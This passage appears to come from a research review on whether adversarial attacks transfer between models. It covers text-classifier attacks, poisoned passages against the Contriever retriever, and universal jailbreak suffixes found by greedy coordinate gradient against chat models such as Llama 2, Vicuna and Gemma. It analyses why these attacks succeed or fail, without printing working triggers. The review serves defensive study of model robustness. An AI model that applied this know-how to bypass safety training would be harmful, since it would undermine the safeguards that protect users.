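TextGrad's success rate falls by 29 to 44 points when its attacks are transferred to another model. Hou and colleagues conclude that it transfers better than the alternatives in nearly all cases, but BAE-R does slightly better in five of the six model pairs. On average, the two methods transfer almost equally well, at 56.6% and 56.3%. The gradient gave TextGrad an eight-point advantage on the source model, but almost none of it carried over.

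Even these rates probably overstate how well the attacks transfer. Hou and colleagues showed four annotators 100 texts that both TextGrad and BAE-R had successfully attacked. The annotators' labels matched the original for only 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE-R's. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, any competent classifier should change its answer, so some of the apparent transfer may be correct classification of a text whose meaning has changed.

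Guo and colleagues report far higher transfer for GBDA. They optimised its token distribution on GPT-2 fine-tuned for each task, then tested samples from that distribution on other classifiers for the same task. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Target model | AG News, before | AG News, after | IMDB, before | IMDB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.1% | 8.8% | 93.0% | 8.5% |
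| ALBERT | 94.7% | 7.5% | 93.8% | 13.1% |
| RoBERTa | 94.7% | 10.7% | 95.2% | 17.4% |
| XLNet | – | – | 93.8% | 12.1% |

These figures aren't comparable with TextGrad's, because the attacker could try up to 1,000 samples per text and stop when the target model's prediction changed. An attack with a 0.3% chance of success on each independent try would succeed 95% of the time this way. The actual chance per try was probably higher. Guo and colleagues report an average of 107 tries for BERT on AG News. If this includes the 8.8% of texts on which all 1,000 tries failed, those texts contribute 88 to the average, and the others took only about 20 tries each.

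Guo and colleagues found that the attack transferred better when they loosened the similarity penalty, which allowed larger edits. Larger edits may depend less on one model's exact decision boundary, but they are also more likely to change the text's correct label. On AG News, the similarity score between original and edited texts was 0.90 when they attacked GPT-2 directly and 0.69 when they transferred the attack to BERT. Human labels for the edited texts would show how much of the improvement in transfer comes from changes in meaning.

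### Retrievers

Attacks on retrievers transfer between models much less well. The passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised for Contriever transferred well to other datasets but succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, even though the two retrievers share their architecture, tokeniser and original pre-training.

The transferred passages failed because they depended on the first model, not because the fine-tuned version resisted attacks. Fifty passages optimised directly against the fine-tuned version worked on most Natural Questions queries.

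The attack passages may have depended on the unusually long vectors that Contriever gives them. Fine-tuning doesn't specifically train the retriever to keep producing long vectors for the same gibberish. If this explanation is right, the fine-tuned model should give the transferred passages vectors of ordinary length. A researcher could check this by encoding the existing passages with both models and comparing the vector lengths, without running another search.

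### Chat models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* claimed in 2023 that suffixes optimised on a few open chat models could make many other models, including commercial ones, answer harmful requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used greedy coordinate gradient to find three triggers for each of 21 sources, each a single model or a small group of models. Four of the sources were models they had fine-tuned themselves.

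Meade and colleagues kept most other things fixed. All 63 triggers have 20 tokens, and every search used the same 25 requests and lasted at most 24 hours. For the main transfer tests, they tried the triggers on those same 25 requests, so only the model changed. They measured how much each trigger raised the share of responses that Llama-Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, labelled as harmful, counting any decrease as zero.

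The first tests used the three sources that had worked best in 2023, which were made up of Vicuna and Guanaco models. Some of the resulting triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase in harmful responses was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one Starling model. With three triggers and 25 requests, each source had no successes in 75 trials. If the trials were independent, this would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

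Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling have all had preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The other chat models learnt only from example responses. Triggers transferred least to the preference-optimised models, but those models also resisted triggers optimised directly on them. Triggers optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate of harmful responses by an average of only four percentage points (three successes in 75 trials), so their failure on Llama-2-7B-Chat is unsurprising.

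Transfer in the other direction also failed. The two Llama 2 models share training data, a tokeniser and most of their architecture, but the larger model's resistance to direct attacks may alone explain the failure. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the Contriever result that triggers are specific to one model.

More surprisingly, Vicuna's triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat but not to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The version of Vicuna that Meade and colleagues used started from the same pre-trained Llama 2 model as Llama-2-7B-Chat and has the same architecture and tokeniser, while MPT-7B-Chat has different pre-training and a different tokeniser. Llama-2-7B-Chat's later safety training evidently mattered more here than the common origin.

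Meade and colleagues tested whether a model could acquire Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance to triggers by imitation. They trained another Llama 2 model on conversations containing Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses, and it learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests but did not become robust to attack. On ordinary harmful requests, the two models had average harmful-response rates of 0.2% and 0%. However, triggers optimised on the imitation model succeeded within a few steps, while Llama-2-7B-Chat was slow and difficult to attack.

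The comparison between training methods doesn't fully isolate their effects, because Starling was trained from OpenChat, a model without preference optimisation that also resisted some transferred triggers. Starling may have inherited part of its resistance. Attacking both models directly would help to show what preference optimisation added.

Meade and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable triggers exist. They call transfer consistent if a trigger works on a majority of the other models, and reliable if most searches find a good trigger. Greedy coordinate gradient failed by these standards. They reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5-turbo using the 2023 success criterion, which is based on standard refusal phrases, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on the results from these commercial systems because the developers may have added defences or input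 filters.

As in retrieval, changing the text weakened the attack less than changing the model. Triggers that worked on models without preference optimisation usually also worked on requests from other benchmarks.

All 13 models date from 2023 or early 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, that transfer varied greatly between targets. They optimised text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others without any images. The same suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Success tended to be higher when the target used the same underlying language model as the source, while sharing a vision component made little difference.

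In 2026, Wertheizer and colleagues successfully attacked Mistral-7B with suffixes from several source models. Mistral-7B is an older model and easy to attack, so this result doesn't contradict the failures on Llama 2 and Gemma.

### Shared training data

Models trained on the same data may learn the same misleading correlations, and a trigger that exploits one of these correlations should work on every model that learnt it. This explains the SNLI results well. The held-out ELMo model had learnt from sentences in which "nobody" usually signals a contradiction, so the trigger worked even though the model's embeddings were different.

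Shared training data does not fully explain the other results. All four SQuAD models were trained on the same questions, yet the ELMo-based model was highly vulnerable to one trigger and barely affected by another. Attack passages optimised against Contriever failed on a model that had started with the same weights. Attacks that exploit a correlation in the training data can transfer between models, but gradient search also finds weaknesses with no obvious source in the data.

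If this explanation is right, the optimisation corpus affects transfer by changing which correlations the search exploits. Triggers found by searching on SNLI should transfer to other models trained on SNLI, even those with different architectures. Triggers found on general text should depend more on pre-training and so transfer best between models with similar pre-training corpora. AToP's transfer from RoBERTa to BERT fits this prediction, but it is only weak support without a random-word baseline or a second optimisation corpus.

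### The geometric account

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* proposes that a language model represents a gibberish trigger much as it represents meaningful text of the kind the attacker wants. For example, if the vectors for the trigger lie near those for racist statements, the model may continue as it would after such a statement.

To test this on GPT-2, the researchers averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence's tokens, then reduced the resulting 768-dimensional vectors to between 3 and 250 dimensions. On average, the triggers were closer to the target text used in the search, and to similar unseen text, than to sentences on other subjects.

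The evidence covers only three triggers, and reducing the number of dimensions can distort distances. For the vaccination and flat-Earth triggers, sentences arguing the opposite view were also nearby, and the model's output sometimes took that view too. The position of these triggers seems to reflect their subject more than the opinion the attacker wanted.

The researchers didn't measure where a second model places the same triggers, so they haven't tested whether geometry explains transfer. They observe transfer between models with the same tokenisation algorithm but treat its cause as an open problem. A shared tokeniser is not enough, since Vicuna's triggers failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It also doesn't always help the attack, since RoBERTa uses GPT-2's tokeniser but kept more of its accuracy than the other targets in the GBDA experiments.

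If the geometric account is right, the target text matters more than the input text, because the target determines which region of the vector space the trigger has to reach. Replacing one set of target sentences with another on the same subject should therefore change transfer little. This fits the earlier finding that thirty handwritten statements worked about as well as a collection of tweets, though that finding concerned success on GPT-2 itself, not transfer. The account makes no clear prediction for sentiment or SNLI triggers, where the target is a label rather than text.

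### Attacks on text and attacks on representations

Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks on the input, which any model can receive, from attacks on a model's internal vectors. They argue that input attacks can transfer because different models may respond to the same input in the same way. Internal attacks usually won't transfer, because each model arranges its vectors differently.

They show this for a simple network that computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation of an input and $w$ turns it into an output. A second network has

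$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both.

Now suppose that an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation. This changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack of its length on the first network, the typical size of the second change relative to the first is about

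$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For a representation with 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1.2%, and the change is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

To test the argument on language models, Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors each. These vectors are fed directly into the model and need not match any tokens. Soft prompts optimised on one model almost always failed on independently developed models with vectors of the same size, but they transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model (the original and checkpoints from three fine-tuning runs).

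The versions of Llama 3 represented the same text with very similar vectors. Their cosine similarity averaged above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure, centred kernel alignment, reached 0.99 even for some independently developed models. It was less informative because it ignores rotations, and a rotation is what stops the attack from transferring in the simple network.

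The soft-prompt attacks varied greatly between random seeds, which limits what the experiment can show. For the contrast with text attacks on language models, Gupta and colleagues relied on the 2023 suffix results instead of running a new test. Meade and colleagues had already found that this kind of transfer was inconsistent. The new experiments with vision-language models show that text suffixes can transfer but often don't.

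The theory is hard to apply mainly because it assumes two networks that behave identically on every input. Real models may agree on ordinary text and still respond differently to gibberish. Llama-2-7B-Chat and its imitation both refused ordinary harmful requests, but one was much easier to attack with triggers than the other. The Contriever passages failed even on a closely related model, although they were also text. Putting an attack into text makes transfer possible, but the second model must also respond to that text in a similar way.

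Some attacks, such as Gao and Oates's, add a single vector to every token's embedding. The theory predicts that this vector will have little effect on a model whose embeddings are unrelated to those of the attacked model, whichever reviews the attacker used to find it.

The simple theory implies that both models respond identically to any text trigger, so the corpus used to optimise a trigger should not affect how much of its success transfers. If real models agree mainly on ordinary text, the corpus could affect transfer by steering the search towards more or less ordinary triggers. In that case, fluent triggers should transfer better than gibberish triggers that work equally well on the source model.

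None of these experiments changes only the optimisation corpus and then measures transfer to another model. A researcher could search for triggers on one film-review classifier, once using its training reviews and once using Wikitext. They could then test both sets of triggers on two other classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on the same reviews and one on a different collection. All three classifiers would need to be about equally easy to attack directly. If shared training data drives transfer, the triggers found on the reviews should keep more of their effect on the classifier trained on those reviews than on the other one, and the Wikitext triggers should show a smaller difference.
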